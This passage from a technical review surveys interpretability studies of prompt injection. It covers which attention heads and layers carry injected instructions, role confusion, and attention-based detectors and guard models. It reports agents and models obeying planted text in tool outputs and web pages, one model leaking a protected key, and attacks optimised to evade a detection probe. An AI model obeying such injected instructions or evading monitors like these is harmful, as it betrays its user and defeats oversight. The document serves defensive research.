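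Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by sparing the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. They removed up to 20 per cent of a model's heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then tested the model on 19 tasks. With this control, removing induction heads from models with more than 1 billion parameters did about as much damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still did substantial damage, and the gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

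The result depends on the measure of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues compare how well a model predicts the 500th and 50th tokens of a text. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. Repeated names and phrases help a model predict later tokens in ordinary text, but a task such as finding opposites requires an answer that is not in the prompt.

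In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training and lost them later. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction is a simpler mechanism from which some function-vector heads develop.

Induction heads remain essential when the task itself is to recognise a repeated pattern. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that removing one induction head from Llama-3.1-8B had little effect on recall, the share of inputs containing the pattern that the model recognised. Removing three or more lowered recall by about 75 per cent.

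Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a task in which copying an example and applying a rule give different answers. In one prompt, "big" adds the ending "-or" to a made-up noun, "one" adds "-um" and "many" adds "-nak". The prompt also gives "zud-or-um" for one big zud. The correct form for many big wugs is "wug-or-nak", but copying the closest example gives "wug-or-um". Of 17 models, six strongly favoured the copied answer, eight the correct one, and three were in between.

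Suppressing the copying did not make the models apply the rules. Switching off attention heads that favoured the copied answer made that answer less likely in several models, but they still preferred it. In a model with 360 million parameters, a training penalty cut ten such heads' attention to the misleading ending almost to zero, but the model still never wrote the correct form. It learned to write that form from documents that define endings and then use them to answer questions.

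These studies make it plausible that a model uses different heads to follow an instruction than to repeat one, but they do not establish this for prompt injection. Yin and Steinhardt's models inferred tasks from examples, while a hidden sentence in an email states its task in words, and the model may represent a stated task differently. Yang and colleagues' prompts contained no competing instructions from different people. Still, their result suggests that reducing copying will not necessarily make an assistant follow its user more reliably.

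### Obedience changes only when late layers change

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, used activation patching to find the layers at which they could turn an obedient response into a refusal. They studied five models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, focusing on Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. Each model played a customer service agent for an invented company and received 300 messages. Some contained a direct injection, some hid one in a plausible story, and others were ordinary questions.

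For each layer $\ell$, they averaged the model's states at the last token of the prompt over the runs in which it had resisted an attack. They then took the runs in which it had obeyed, replaced its state at the same place with this average $\mu_\ell$, and let it continue:

$$\text{flip rate}(\ell) = \frac{\text{obedient runs that turn into refusals when } \mu_\ell \text{ is inserted}}{\text{all obedient runs}}$$

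A linear probe could distinguish attacks from ordinary questions with at least 80 per cent accuracy from the first layer on. Patching had little effect in the first half of the model and a large effect later. At the most effective layer, it reversed obedience in 77 to 92 per cent of cases, depending on the model. That layer was between 63 and 91 per cent of the way through the network.

Early detection is compatible with late influence. The probe in the first layer probably recognises typical vocabulary. On attacks with disguised spelling, a detector at layer 1 caught only 13.3 per cent, while one at layer 24 caught them all. Patching the last token in an early layer leaves the injected text intact at its own positions, so later attention heads can carry its information back to the last token.

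Several controls support the late effect. On some prompts, Qwen3-4B obeyed in some attempts and resisted in others, so Wen and colleagues could compare interventions without changing the prompt. At layer 24, inserting the average resisting state raised the probability of resistance from 0.57 to 0.93. The average obedient state left it almost unchanged, at 0.54, and a random vector of the same size lowered it to 0.15. Eight directions out of 2,560 were enough to flip 81.0 per cent of responses, compared with 90.5 per cent for the whole state.

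The researchers then checked whether layer 24 itself computes whatever makes the model obey. They replaced the whole state, only the layer's attention output, or only its feed-forward output.

| Layer of Qwen3-4B | Whole state | Attention output only | Feed-forward output only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 8 | 7.1% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 16 | 15.5% | 6.0% | 9.5% |
| 24 | 90.5% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
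| 32 | 85.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |

Neither block accounts for the effect at layer 24, so most of the relevant information must reach that layer through the residual stream. Wen and colleagues therefore call the layer a leverage point, not the place where the model computes its decision. Some earlier attention heads must have moved information from the injected text to the last token, because only attention moves information between positions. Patching whole states cannot show whether those heads include copying heads, function-vector heads or neither.

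#### Weaker results for indirect injection

The large effects came from attacks in the user's own message. To study indirect injection, Wen and colleagues placed instructions inside 600 simulated search results on 300 topics. The flip rate reached only 43.3 per cent, at the last layer, and a random vector of the same size produced the same rate. The intervention therefore gave no evidence of a state specific to resisting indirect injections.

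They attribute the failure to the average they inserted, which mixed resistance with the content of hundreds of topics. In a separate pilot with 60 prompts, they instead inserted the average resisting state from direct attacks. This flipped 95.5 per cent of 44 obedient responses at layer 24, compared with 15.9 per cent for the pilot's own average. The explanation is reasonable, but the successful test was small and used different prompts from the failed test.

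The method also failed on agents, which are assistants that take several steps and call tools such as an email program. With Mistral-7B, patching a single token worked no better than inserting a random vector. When Qwen3-4B reasoned in writing before it answered, the highest flip rate fell to 21 per cent. In both settings the model produces many tokens before it finishes responding, and Wen and colleagues suspect that its compliance depends on many of them.

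Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, obtained a clearer effect in agents. They used AgentDojo, a test environment in which planted text is meant to redirect agents as they work with tools. They paired runs that had the same user task and form of tool output but differed in whether the agent obeyed the planted text. Inserting a state from an obedient run at layer 20 made the attack succeed in 65.4 per cent of the runs that had resisted, compared with 5.6 per cent for a random direction. The opposite swap lowered success in the obedient runs to 15.2 per cent. Matching the runs closely may explain why this worked when an average over many topics did not.

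The same study tested whether models represent the difference between a command to carry out and a command that is just part of a text. The researchers presented a simple sum either as a request or as part of a note to summarise, with and without quotation marks. A probe on the internal state of Qwen-2.5-7B separated the two roles with an AUROC of 0.924. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so guessing scores 0.5. A classifier using only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 0.508.

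The direction that separates the roles also affected behaviour in a controlled test, but again only in later layers. Yu and colleagues took pairs of requests for different tools, a weather service and a calculator, and swapped only the part of the state that lies along this direction. The swap never changed the model's choice of tool at layers up to 16, but changed it in 82 to 98 per cent of cases at layers 18 to 22. Swapping everything else in the state changed the choice in at most 7 per cent of cases. The pairs differed in the tool requested, not in who gave the command, so the test does not prove that the model normally uses this direction to decide whom to obey. In attacks on an agent that used the messaging service Slack, moving states along this direction hardly reduced the success rate, while using a direction calculated from obedient and resisting runs lowered it from about 35 to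 21 per cent.

The effect of editing one position may not last through a longer task. Attacks succeeded 25.0 per cent of the time at an agent's first step after an edit to a single token at layer 24, but 84.1 per cent of the time at the third step or later. Editing the whole tool output lowered the overall rate from 54.2 to 32.3 per cent. One explanation is that later heads read the injected instruction again from positions that the single-token edit left unchanged. An attention gate, which limits which sources a head can read from, would act on this transfer rather than on the words the model writes.

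### Who the model takes to be speaking

A model may obey a hidden sentence because it represents the sentence as coming from its user. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) developed probes to measure this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. Chat systems label each passage with a role, such as user message or tool output. The researchers put the same passages of web text under each of five role labels and trained a probe to identify the label from the model's internal state. Because the text was the same under every label, the probe could learn only the effect of the labels.

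In real conversations, the style of the text also affected the probes' results. Messages written by users still registered as mostly user text under a tool label. In four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, the average probability the probe gave to the user role, called Userness, was between 76 and 88 per cent. The label had some influence, but much less than a secure boundary would require.

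The researchers then tested whether Userness predicts obedience. They placed the same harmful command inside 212 different pieces of surrounding text, embedded these in web pages, and asked an agent to summarise the pages. For 1,000 attempts, they measured the average Userness of the command alone, before the agent generated any output. The attack succeeded 2 per cent of the time in the group of attempts with the lowest Userness, and the success rate rose almost steadily across groups to 70 per cent in the highest. Userness still predicted success when the researchers controlled for the role that the surrounding text claimed.

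This result counts against copying as a complete explanation of obedience, because copying heads had the same command to copy in failed and successful attacks. However, the surrounding text may have changed how strongly these heads attended to the command, and the researchers did not measure that attention.

Userness correlates with success, but both could depend on some other property of the surrounding text. A related experiment comes closer to showing causation. The researchers took injected text that imitated a different role and rewrote it in a neutral style, keeping its argument. The probe's score for the imitated role fell from 79 to 29 per cent, and the success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent. This evidence is strong but not conclusive, because rewriting can change more than the apparent speaker.

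Models also use cues other than style. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the sender of particular passages and found that misleading content and misleading structure both caused errors. Some models relied more on content and others more on structure. In a small artificial model, training against misleading content increased the errors caused by misleading structure.

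Edelman and colleagues also compared how often six commercial models followed planted instructions with how often they followed the same instructions from the real user. The ratio ranged from 63 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to slightly over 100 per cent for Claude Opus 5. The attacker in these tests could put any text into a tool's output, while a real tool might remove some of it.

Induction-like heads might help a model resist this confusion. Chat formats start each message with a special marker and the name of its role, and ordinary text cannot produce the marker. A model could identify a passage's source by finding the most recent marker and retrieving the role name after it. Edelman and colleagues point out that two layers are enough for this and that the operation resembles an induction head's. Their results show that models also rely on less dependable cues. But if a model does use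 such heads to track who is speaking, weakening them could make it more likely to mistake an outsider's text for the user's.

#### Noticing an injection and obeying it

A model can also represent an injection clearly and still not obey it. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared successful and unsuccessful attacks on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They counted an attack as successful only if the response followed the injected instruction, not if it merely quoted, translated or warned about the text. They measured how well different internal signals separated each group of attacks from the same 1,000 harmless inputs.

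| Signal | Model | AUROC, successful attacks | AUROC, unsuccessful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected text resembles a system message | Qwen | 0.822 | 0.631 |
| Injected text resembles a system message | Gemma | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Probe for the presence of an injection | Qwen | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| Probe for the presence of an injection | Gemma | 0.821 | 0.980 |

The role measure, adapted from Ye and colleagues' method, and an attention-based detector both responded more to attacks that succeeded. The presence probe responded more to attacks that failed, perhaps because an obvious injection is easier for the probe to detect and for the model to reject. The successful and failed attacks also differed in wording, and Gupta and Tembey had replaced some failed attacks with versions that worked. Part of the difference in the measurements may therefore come from the text of the attacks rather than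 the model's response to it.

### A suspected case of induction

The studies of late layers and roles do not examine copying itself. Zenity Labs' *0-click indirect prompt injection with tool use* describes an attempt to trace a successful injection in Qwen3-1.7B with attribution graphs, and suggests that induction may have played a part. These graphs break down the model's internal states into features, which ideally correspond to recognisable concepts, and estimate how strongly each feature influences other features and the logits of possible next tokens.

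In the main example, the user asked for information and the assistant called a legitimate tool to get it. The tool's output contained an injected instruction, and the assistant then began a call to a second tool that the attacker had chosen. The researchers followed the graph backwards from this second call, and one strong path led to the marker that had opened the first call.

The same two tokens came directly before the marker in both places. An induction head would match them and promote the marker again, so the model might have been repeating an earlier pattern instead of following the injected instruction. If so, induction contributed to the attack by copying from the assistant's own earlier turn, not from the injected text.

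The wider data did not support induction as the full explanation. All 544 prompts in the set had the same structure, including the earlier tool call, so that structure alone cannot explain why only some of the injections worked. Zenity Labs concluded that other features must interact with it. Induction could still make any tool call more likely, with those features determining whether the model makes the attacker's call. Testing this would require comparable prompts without the earlier call.

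The interventions are also hard to interpret. Changing some features at the last token made the model ask the user whether to proceed, which suggests that these features influence obedience. But several of the most influential features had no recognisable meaning. Strengthening a pair of features at the injected text lowered the probability of a tool call from 76.2 to 38.1 per cent, and pushing them in the opposite direction lowered it to 45.7 per cent. If these features specifically promoted the call, the two changes should have had opposite effects. A general disturbance of the model seems at least as likely an explanation.

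A simpler example from the same study gives some support for a link between copying and obeying. The researchers removed the tools and put the injected request directly in the user's message. The model obeyed, and its reply began with a word from the request. Features at that word's position in the prompt, not at the last token, drove the choice of the word. When the researchers changed three of these features, the model directed the request at the user instead of carrying it out. This resembles the case of the printed word, where repeating the instruction and obeying it coincide. But this evidence comes from one prompt in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and the graph does not identify the attention heads that carried the information.

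### How to separate the two routes

None of these studies switched off copying heads during an injection and then measured repetition and obedience separately. SecFid's inserted questions would suit this experiment. Researchers could switch off token induction heads, concept induction heads and function-vector heads in turn, and compare each result with the effect of switching off random heads.

Suppose the model is asked to translate a passage that contains the question about Stanford. If token induction heads drive obedience, the model should answer "California" less often when those heads are turned off. If they only help it reproduce exact strings, it might still answer "California" but misspell an unusual name in the translation. Turning off concept induction heads would test Premise 2 more seriously, because they carry the meaning of words and could bring the content of an instruction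 to the place where the model acts on it. An effect on obedience would count only if the model could still follow the user's own request to translate the passage.

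## Attention to injected text as a warning sign

In a standard transformer, only attention moves information from one token to another, so an assistant can copy or obey a hidden sentence only if some attention heads draw on it. The model already computes the attention weights, so a developer can check them for a shift from the user's instruction to an email or a web page. Detectors based on this idea work well on short prompts and less well on agents. They also provide the most direct measurements so far of attention heads during an injection, although their designers did not test whether those heads copy.

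### The distraction effect

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko et al., 2024) examined attention from the last token of the prompt, where the model produces the first token of its reply. When Llama-3-8B processed ordinary data, some heads at this position attended strongly to the developer's instruction. When the data contained an injection, these heads attended less to that instruction and more to the injected one, which the paper calls the distraction effect. Of the attack types compared, those that succeeded more often also drew more attention away from the developer's instruction.

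Many heads do not show the effect clearly, so the researchers devised a rule for selecting those that do. Let $A_h$ be the attention that head $h$ gives to the instruction. Its mean and standard deviation are $\mu_N$ and $\sigma_N$ over a set of normal inputs, and $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A$ over a set of attacks. The rule selects the head if

$$(\mu_N - k\,\sigma_N) - (\mu_A + k\,\sigma_A) > 0$$

with $k = 4$ by default. A head therefore needs a large drop in attention and little variation within each set. To judge a new input, the detector averages $A_h$ over the set $H$ of selected heads:

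$$\text{focus score} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} A_h$$

It flags the input if the focus score falls below a threshold. The following numbers are invented.

| Head | Normal inputs, mean and deviation | Attacks, mean and deviation | Selection score with $k = 4$ | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.03 | 0.20, 0.04 | 0.48 − 0.36 = 0.12 | Yes |
| B | 0.50, 0.02 | 0.22, 0.03 | 0.42 − 0.34 = 0.08 | Yes |
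| C | 0.70, 0.08 | 0.25, 0.05 | 0.38 − 0.45 = −0.07 | No |

Head C has the largest average drop, but its attention varies too much from one input to the next. If head A gives 0.24 of its attention to the user's request for a summary and head B gives 0.20, the focus score is their average, 0.22. This is below the threshold of 0.40, so the detector flags the email. An ordinary email might give 0.58 and 0.52, and would pass with a focus score of 0.55.

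Hung and colleagues tested the method on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They used AUROC to measure how well it ranks attacks above harmless inputs, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The method scored 0.99 or 1.00 for every model on one set of injections and between 0.97 and 0.99 on another.

In Llama-3-8B, the default rule selected three of the 1,024 heads, which gave an AUROC of 0.986 on the second set. Averaging over all the heads gave 0.821, and a stricter rule that selected only one head gave 0.869. Most of the selected heads were in the first few layers or the middle layers.

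### Heads chosen on a copying task

Hung and colleagues selected the heads using 30 random sentences written by GPT-4, with an instruction to say a particular word. For the attacks, they added a line to each sentence telling the model to say a different word. A model that obeys this line also repeats a word from it, so the selection data cannot be used to distinguish heads that carry the command from heads that copy the word.

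One of the two test sets has a similar problem. It contains no instructions, so the researchers supplied an instruction to say a meaningless string. When they replaced that instruction with other texts on one small model, the AUROC ranged from 0.893 to 0.979. Instructions that dictated the output tended to give better results.

The detector worked just as well on the other test set, whose tasks include correcting grammar, detecting spam and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. This is evidence against simple copying, because heads that only helped to print a dictated word would be less likely to react to an injected request for a grammar correction. Heads that locate the instruction to follow next would react to both kinds of injection.

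In an appendix, Hung and colleagues call their selected heads "induction heads", but their selection rule measures only how much attention falls on the instruction. It doesn't test whether a head attends to the token after an earlier match, or whether it raises that token's logit. No published work appears to measure how many of these heads are also induction heads or retrieval heads.

Such a measurement would be simple, and could use the same top 2 per cent of induction heads as Yin and Steinhardt, or about 20 heads in Llama-3-8B. Three heads chosen at random would include an average of 0.06 heads from that group, so even one match would be notable. A lack of matches would be harder to interpret, because three heads give little to compare, and Zheng and Shi warn that low overlap between two sets of heads does not by itself show that the mechanisms are separate.

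### Successful attacks and failed ones

An injection can be present without affecting the assistant, and a detector may respond to its presence, its effect, or both. Gupta and Tembey used 2,000 attacks on each of two models and compared five internal signals between the successful and failed attacks. They did not count quoting an injection as success. By that standard, 800 attacks succeeded against Qwen and 569 against Gemma.

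Attention Tracker is one of the five signals and uses 19 selected heads in Qwen and 12 in Gemma. Two others are the probe for the presence of an injection and the role measure described earlier. The fourth is an exposure probe, which reads the model's state just before the reply and estimates whether the model has encountered an injection. The fifth is a concept readout, which translates internal states into words and checks for ones such as "fake" and "injection". The table gives each signal's AUROC against the same 1,000 harmless inputs.

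| Signal | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role measure | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Concept readout | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Presence probe | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker was the best of the five at detecting successful attacks on both models, but it detected failed ones poorly. The concept readout and the presence probe did better on failed attacks. Gupta and Tembey suggest that both reflect recognition of a suspicious instruction. Attention Tracker may instead reflect how much the injected text shapes the reply.

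The exposure probe complicates this explanation. Its training labels also marked whether an injection was present, yet it detected successful attacks better than failed ones. A probe's training target therefore does not fully determine which attacks it detects.

Gupta and Tembey had replaced some failed attacks with working versions, which might explain some of the difference. These replacements made up 41 per cent of the successful attacks against Gemma but only 7 per cent of those against Qwen. Attention Tracker's advantage on successful attacks was about 0.25 in both models, so the replacements are probably not the main cause. Other differences in wording and length remain possible causes.

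A developer who wants to catch every injection might choose another signal. Across all attacks, Attention Tracker's AUROC was 0.794 on Qwen and 0.707 on Gemma. The exposure probe was best on Qwen, at 0.836, and the presence probe was best on Gemma, at 0.935.

### Attention in longer agent tasks

Hung and colleagues chose their heads once, on synthetic sentences, and reported that the same heads worked across datasets. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, checked this on agents that read the output of tools. They used the same five models and corrected an error in the original code that could misplace the boundary between instruction and data. They also followed that code in defining focus as a proportion, which differs slightly from the formula in the original paper:

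$$F_h = \frac{A_h(\text{instruction})}{A_h(\text{instruction}) + A_h(\text{data})}$$

This version leaves out attention to formatting and to the start of the text.

Kawasaki and Lee also built an alternative detector, AttnDA, which uses every head. It multiplies each head's focus by a weight and adds up the results. Apart from a small adjustment for stability, the weight is

$$w_h = \frac{\mu_{A} - \mu_{N}}{\sigma^2_{A} + \sigma^2_{N}}$$

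where the means and variances are now those of $F_h$. A head counts for more if its focus differs consistently between attacks and normal inputs. The weight is negative if focus on the instruction falls during attacks and positive if it rises.

The table shows the average AUROC over the five models. "Synthetic" means the researchers fitted the detector on sentences like those of Hung and colleagues. "Same source" means they fitted it on other examples from the same dataset as the test examples.

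| Test data | Attention Tracker, synthetic | AttnDA, synthetic | Attention Tracker, same source | AttnDA, same source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts (deepset) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Emails to an assistant (LLMail-Inject) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Tool outputs (InjecAgent) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Longer agent tasks (AgentDojo) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

The original heads transferred well to short prompts and fairly well to emails, but on AgentDojo they were little better than guessing. Selecting new heads on AgentDojo raised the result only to 0.62.

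A new threshold would not solve the problem. AUROC measures ranking independently of any threshold, so a low value means that harmless inputs and attacks receive similar scores. In Llama-3-8B, the focus scores of the two groups largely overlapped on AgentDojo.

Part of the reason may be that AgentDojo's tool outputs are much longer than the short prompts. Hung and colleagues had found that the length of the data affected the focus score only slightly, but they had not tested structured output from an agent's tools.

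Kawasaki and Lee found another reason in the smallest model, Qwen2-1.5B. On AgentDojo, about 42 per cent of the heads gave a larger share of their attention to the user's instruction when an injection was present. Attention Tracker's rule discards these heads, while AttnDA can use them. The weights that AttnDA learned on AgentDojo also barely resembled those it learned elsewhere, with a cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.17, where 1 would mean the same pattern. The detector may therefore need different heads in agents, although AttnDA reached only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo when trained on other data.

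These results are less certain than the averages suggest, because the AgentDojo test had only 51 examples. About a quarter of the heads in Qwen2-1.5B did not keep a stable sign when the researchers resampled the data. Kawasaki and Lee also labelled inputs by whether they contained an injection, not by whether the attack succeeded. If the models resisted many of the attacks, Gupta and Tembey's results suggest that Attention Tracker would detect injections poorly even without a transfer problem.

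Reading the attention weights also takes more memory. Fast implementations of attention do not return the full table of weights. With an implementation that does, memory use at 2,048 tokens rose from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes. Kawasaki and Lee point out that the detector needs only the last token's weights, so better code could avoid much of this increase.

### Separate probes for presence and success

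A developer may not want to block an email just because it contains an injection. If the assistant would ignore the injection, blocking the email deprives the user of a summary for no benefit. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains two probes on attention weights, one to detect an injection and one to predict whether it will succeed.

Both probes take as input the focus proportion $F_h$ of every head at the last token of the prompt. Each computes

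$$p = \sigma\Big(\sum_h w_h F_h + b\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. Training penalises non-zero weights, so each probe ends up using only some of the heads. The existence probe learns from clean inputs and attacks. The breach probe learns only from attacks, with labels that record whether the model followed the injection. BASIS rejects an input if both probabilities exceed their thresholds, before the model writes anything.

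The researchers tested six models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on four tasks: classifying sentiment, translating, summarising and answering questions about a passage. The existence probe and Attention Tracker both detected injections with an AUROC of 1.000 on every model. But the existence probe was poor at distinguishing successful attacks from failed ones, with an AUROC of 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the breach probe.

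Most of that improvement seems to come from the labels rather than from using two probes. A single probe trained on all inputs to predict success reached 0.949.

On simple tasks, BASIS made far fewer needless rejections than Attention Tracker. With the plainest instructions for classifying sentiment, 322 of 500 attacks on Qwen3-8B failed. Attention Tracker rejected all 322, while BASIS rejected 12.4 per cent of them. The successful attacks that BASIS let through made up 1.6 per cent of all 500. BASIS did worse on translation. On Qwen3-32B, it rejected between 22 and 38 per cent of the failed attacks, depending on the instructions, and let through successful ones that made up between 6 and 19 per cent of all attacks.

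An attacker with access to the probes' scores can weaken the defence. Qin and colleagues optimised attacks on Qwen3-8B to succeed while lowering the breach probe's score. With the more effective of two methods, 24 per cent of the attacks succeeded and got past BASIS, compared with 0.6 per cent of ordinary attacks in the same setting.

The two probes used largely different heads. In Qwen3-8B, the existence probe typically used about ten heads per task, most of which attended less to the instruction when an injection was present. The breach probe used 100 to 300 heads, with roughly equal numbers of positive and negative weights. For summarisation with Mistral-Nemo, the existence probe's seven heads were mostly in early layers, while the breach probe's 149 heads were mainly in middle and late layers. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that swapping a model's internal states changes its behaviour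 mainly when the swap is made in later layers, but a probe's weights show only which heads help with prediction.

Attention Tracker flagged every failed attack in BASIS's sentiment tests, but in Gupta and Tembey's comparison it separated failed attacks poorly from harmless inputs. Differences between the attacks probably explain much of this. Qin and colleagues' ordinary attacks added a short command at the end of the data, much like the sentences used to select the tracker's attention heads, while Gupta and Tembey's attacks were more varied. Together, the results show that some heads can shift strongly towards an injection that the model then ignores.

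BASIS also does not separate obedience from copying. Each attack told the model to output one of about a hundred fixed phrases, and the success label depended on whether the phrase appeared in the output. So the breach probe may have learned to predict whether the model will obey a command, whether it will reproduce a phrase, or both.

### What attention shows about the route

A large attention weight shows that a head is drawing on a particular position. In successful attacks, several heads draw more on the injected text just before the reply begins, so they may plausibly carry the injection. This gives some support to Premise 2, but it does not show how much information the heads carry, what that information is, or whether the reply depends on it.

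A head's contribution from a position is its attention weight multiplied by the vector that $W_{OV}$ produces there, so a high weight doesn't guarantee a large contribution. An attention weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of only 0.2 on a vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.4. Induction heads without a match are an extreme case, since they attend to the start of the text but write almost nothing from it.

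By the middle layers, the vector at an injected word also contains information from earlier tokens, possibly including the user's request. A head that attends to that position may be retrieving some of this context instead of the word itself. Some information also moves between tokens without producing attention weights to inspect. In Gupta and Tembey's version of Qwen, only ten of the 40 layers use the kind of attention that Attention Tracker can read.

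What an attention head writes depends on its output side. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a defence that changes attention to prevent compliance, lists copying, copy suppression and instruction following as different functions of attention heads. All three kinds of head could attend to the same hidden sentence.

For this reason, Olsson and colleagues scored matching and copying separately. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that a measure based only on matching was worse than one based on the whole head at identifying the training examples that strengthen induction. None of the attention-based detectors includes a copying score.

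Attention Tracker and BASIS are also limited by timing, because they take their measurements at the last token of the prompt, where the model chooses only the first token of its reply. If a planted link appears 50 tokens into a summary, the heads that copy it do most of the copying after the measurement. Wu and colleagues' retrieval score, by contrast, measures copying token by token.

In one of Gupta and Tembey's successful attacks, the trusted instruction contained a secret key that the model was supposed to protect, and the injected text asked for it. Qwen replied with the key. To obey, the model had to use information from the injected text, but the key itself came from the trusted instruction. An attention-based detector might correctly flag this attack even though the model copied nothing from the injection.

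A shift in attention may accompany an attack without causing it to succeed. Yu and colleagues found that attention to the text that wraps a tool's output rose from 0.312 to 0.445 between layers 20 and 24, the same layers where their edit to a single token became less effective. They caution that this measurement does not identify the components responsible.

Blocking the attention gives stronger evidence. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) tested this on tasks that models learn from examples. It blocked only the induction pattern in 1 per cent of the induction heads of a 20-billion-parameter model and left the rest of those heads' attention in place. Performance fell almost as far as it did with the heads switched off entirely, with a difference of at most 4.1 per cent, so most of the heads' contribution to performance came from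 the induction pattern.

A similar test could determine whether Attention Tracker's heads copy. Researchers would have to show that a head attends to an injected word as the model writes it, that the head's output raises the word's logit, and that blocking only this attention makes the word less likely to appear. If blocking it stopped the model from following the injected command but left the word's logit unchanged, the head would be passing on the command by some means other than copying.

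## How a guard model reaches a verdict, and whether it copies one

Premise 3 is that a guard keeps the copying circuits of the language model it was built from, and that these circuits pull its verdict toward the text it reads. No published study appears to have tested the second claim inside a guard. Some studies trace how guards and similar models reach a verdict, and others measure how much a decision changes when the input already contains one. These studies offer little evidence that simple copying causes wrong verdicts, but they do not rule it out.

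### The margin between two labels

The verdict of a generative guard comes down to a comparison of two logits. Call the difference between them the margin:

$$m = z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}}$$

If only these two labels count, the softmax turns the margin into a probability:

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) read the verdicts of two open guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, in this way in *Unread or Unenforced?*. The guard blocks a text when the margin is positive. One of the guards writes two line breaks before its label, so the labels had almost no probability at the first position, and a guard that blocks nearly everything appeared to block nothing. The researchers therefore checked in every run that the two labels' probabilities added up to nearly 1.

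A copying head changes the verdict only if it raises one label more than the other. With $u(t)$ as the vector that yields the logit of token $t$, a head with attention weights $a_j$ adds

$$\Delta m = \sum_j a_j\, x_j\, W_{OV}\,\big(u(\text{unsafe}) - u(\text{safe})\big)^{\top}$$

to the margin, apart from the final rescaling. If the head attends to "safe" in an email about product safety and copies it, $\Delta m$ is negative and the verdict moves toward "safe". If it raises both labels equally, nothing changes.

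Many tokenisers merge a space with the word after it, so "safe" in the middle of a sentence may be a different token from the "safe" that a guard writes after a line break. A head that copies exact tokens would then raise the probability of the wrong token. Concept induction heads might still raise the probability of the right one, since they copy meanings.

The prediction is different for a guard that grades with digits. SelfGrader, the method of Zhang and colleagues described earlier, combines a maliciousness grade $s^{+}$ and a benignness grade $s^{-}$, each from 0 to 9:

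$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}s^{+} + \tfrac{1}{2}(9 - s^{-})$$

If an invoice full of sevens made the model answer 7 to both questions, the score would be 4.5, the same as for any other digit copied into both answers. Copying would therefore pull every score toward the middle of the scale, which could hide an attack or raise a false alarm, depending on the threshold.

### When a three-logit shift flips the verdict

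In the experiments on contextual entrainment, a distracting sentence cut the correct answer's lead by about three logits. The table uses invented margins to show how a shift of that size toward "safe" would affect a guard's verdict.

| Margin before | P(unsafe) before | Margin after | P(unsafe) after | Verdict at a threshold of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.8% | 3 | 95.3% | Stays "unsafe" |
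| 4 | 98.2% | 1 | 73.1% | Stays "unsafe" |
| 2 | 88.1% | −1 | 26.9% | Flips to "safe" |
| 1 | 73.1% | −2 | 11.9% | Flips to "safe" |
| −1 | 26.9% | −4 | 1.8% | Stays "safe" |

The shift divides the odds of "unsafe" by about 20 in every row, but it changes the verdict only when the margin starts between 0 and 3. The verdict can therefore change even when the guard initially gives "unsafe" a probability of 88 per cent.

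Changing the threshold moves this range. If the system blocks everything with a probability above 10 per cent, the critical margin is $\ln(0.1/0.9)$, or about −2.2, and the shift changes the verdict only for texts whose margin starts between −2.2 and 0.8. The texts in the third and fourth rows would stay blocked, while the one in the last row would now get through. The damage depends on how many real texts fall within the range, so the average shift in logits is a poor guide to a guard's error rate.

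### Both labels are already in the prompt

The three-logit figure comes from factual questions, and there is good reason to doubt it applies to guards. In those experiments, the distracting word was not in the prompt until the researchers added it. A generative guard's instructions usually name both labels, so "safe" and "unsafe" are already in the context regardless of what the email says. If each mention of a label raises that label's logit, the instructions raise both logits, and most of the increase cancels in the margin between them. The email can add only the effect of further mentions, and nobody seems to have measured whether the tenth mention of a word adds as much as the first.

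Guard training also acts on these two logits. It rewards the right label on texts that may themselves contain the words "safe" and "unsafe", which should reduce the influence of those words on the guard's verdict to some extent. The factual models had no such training. However, a factual answer often leads by a large logit margin, whereas a guard must classify borderline texts, where a much smaller shift could change the verdict.

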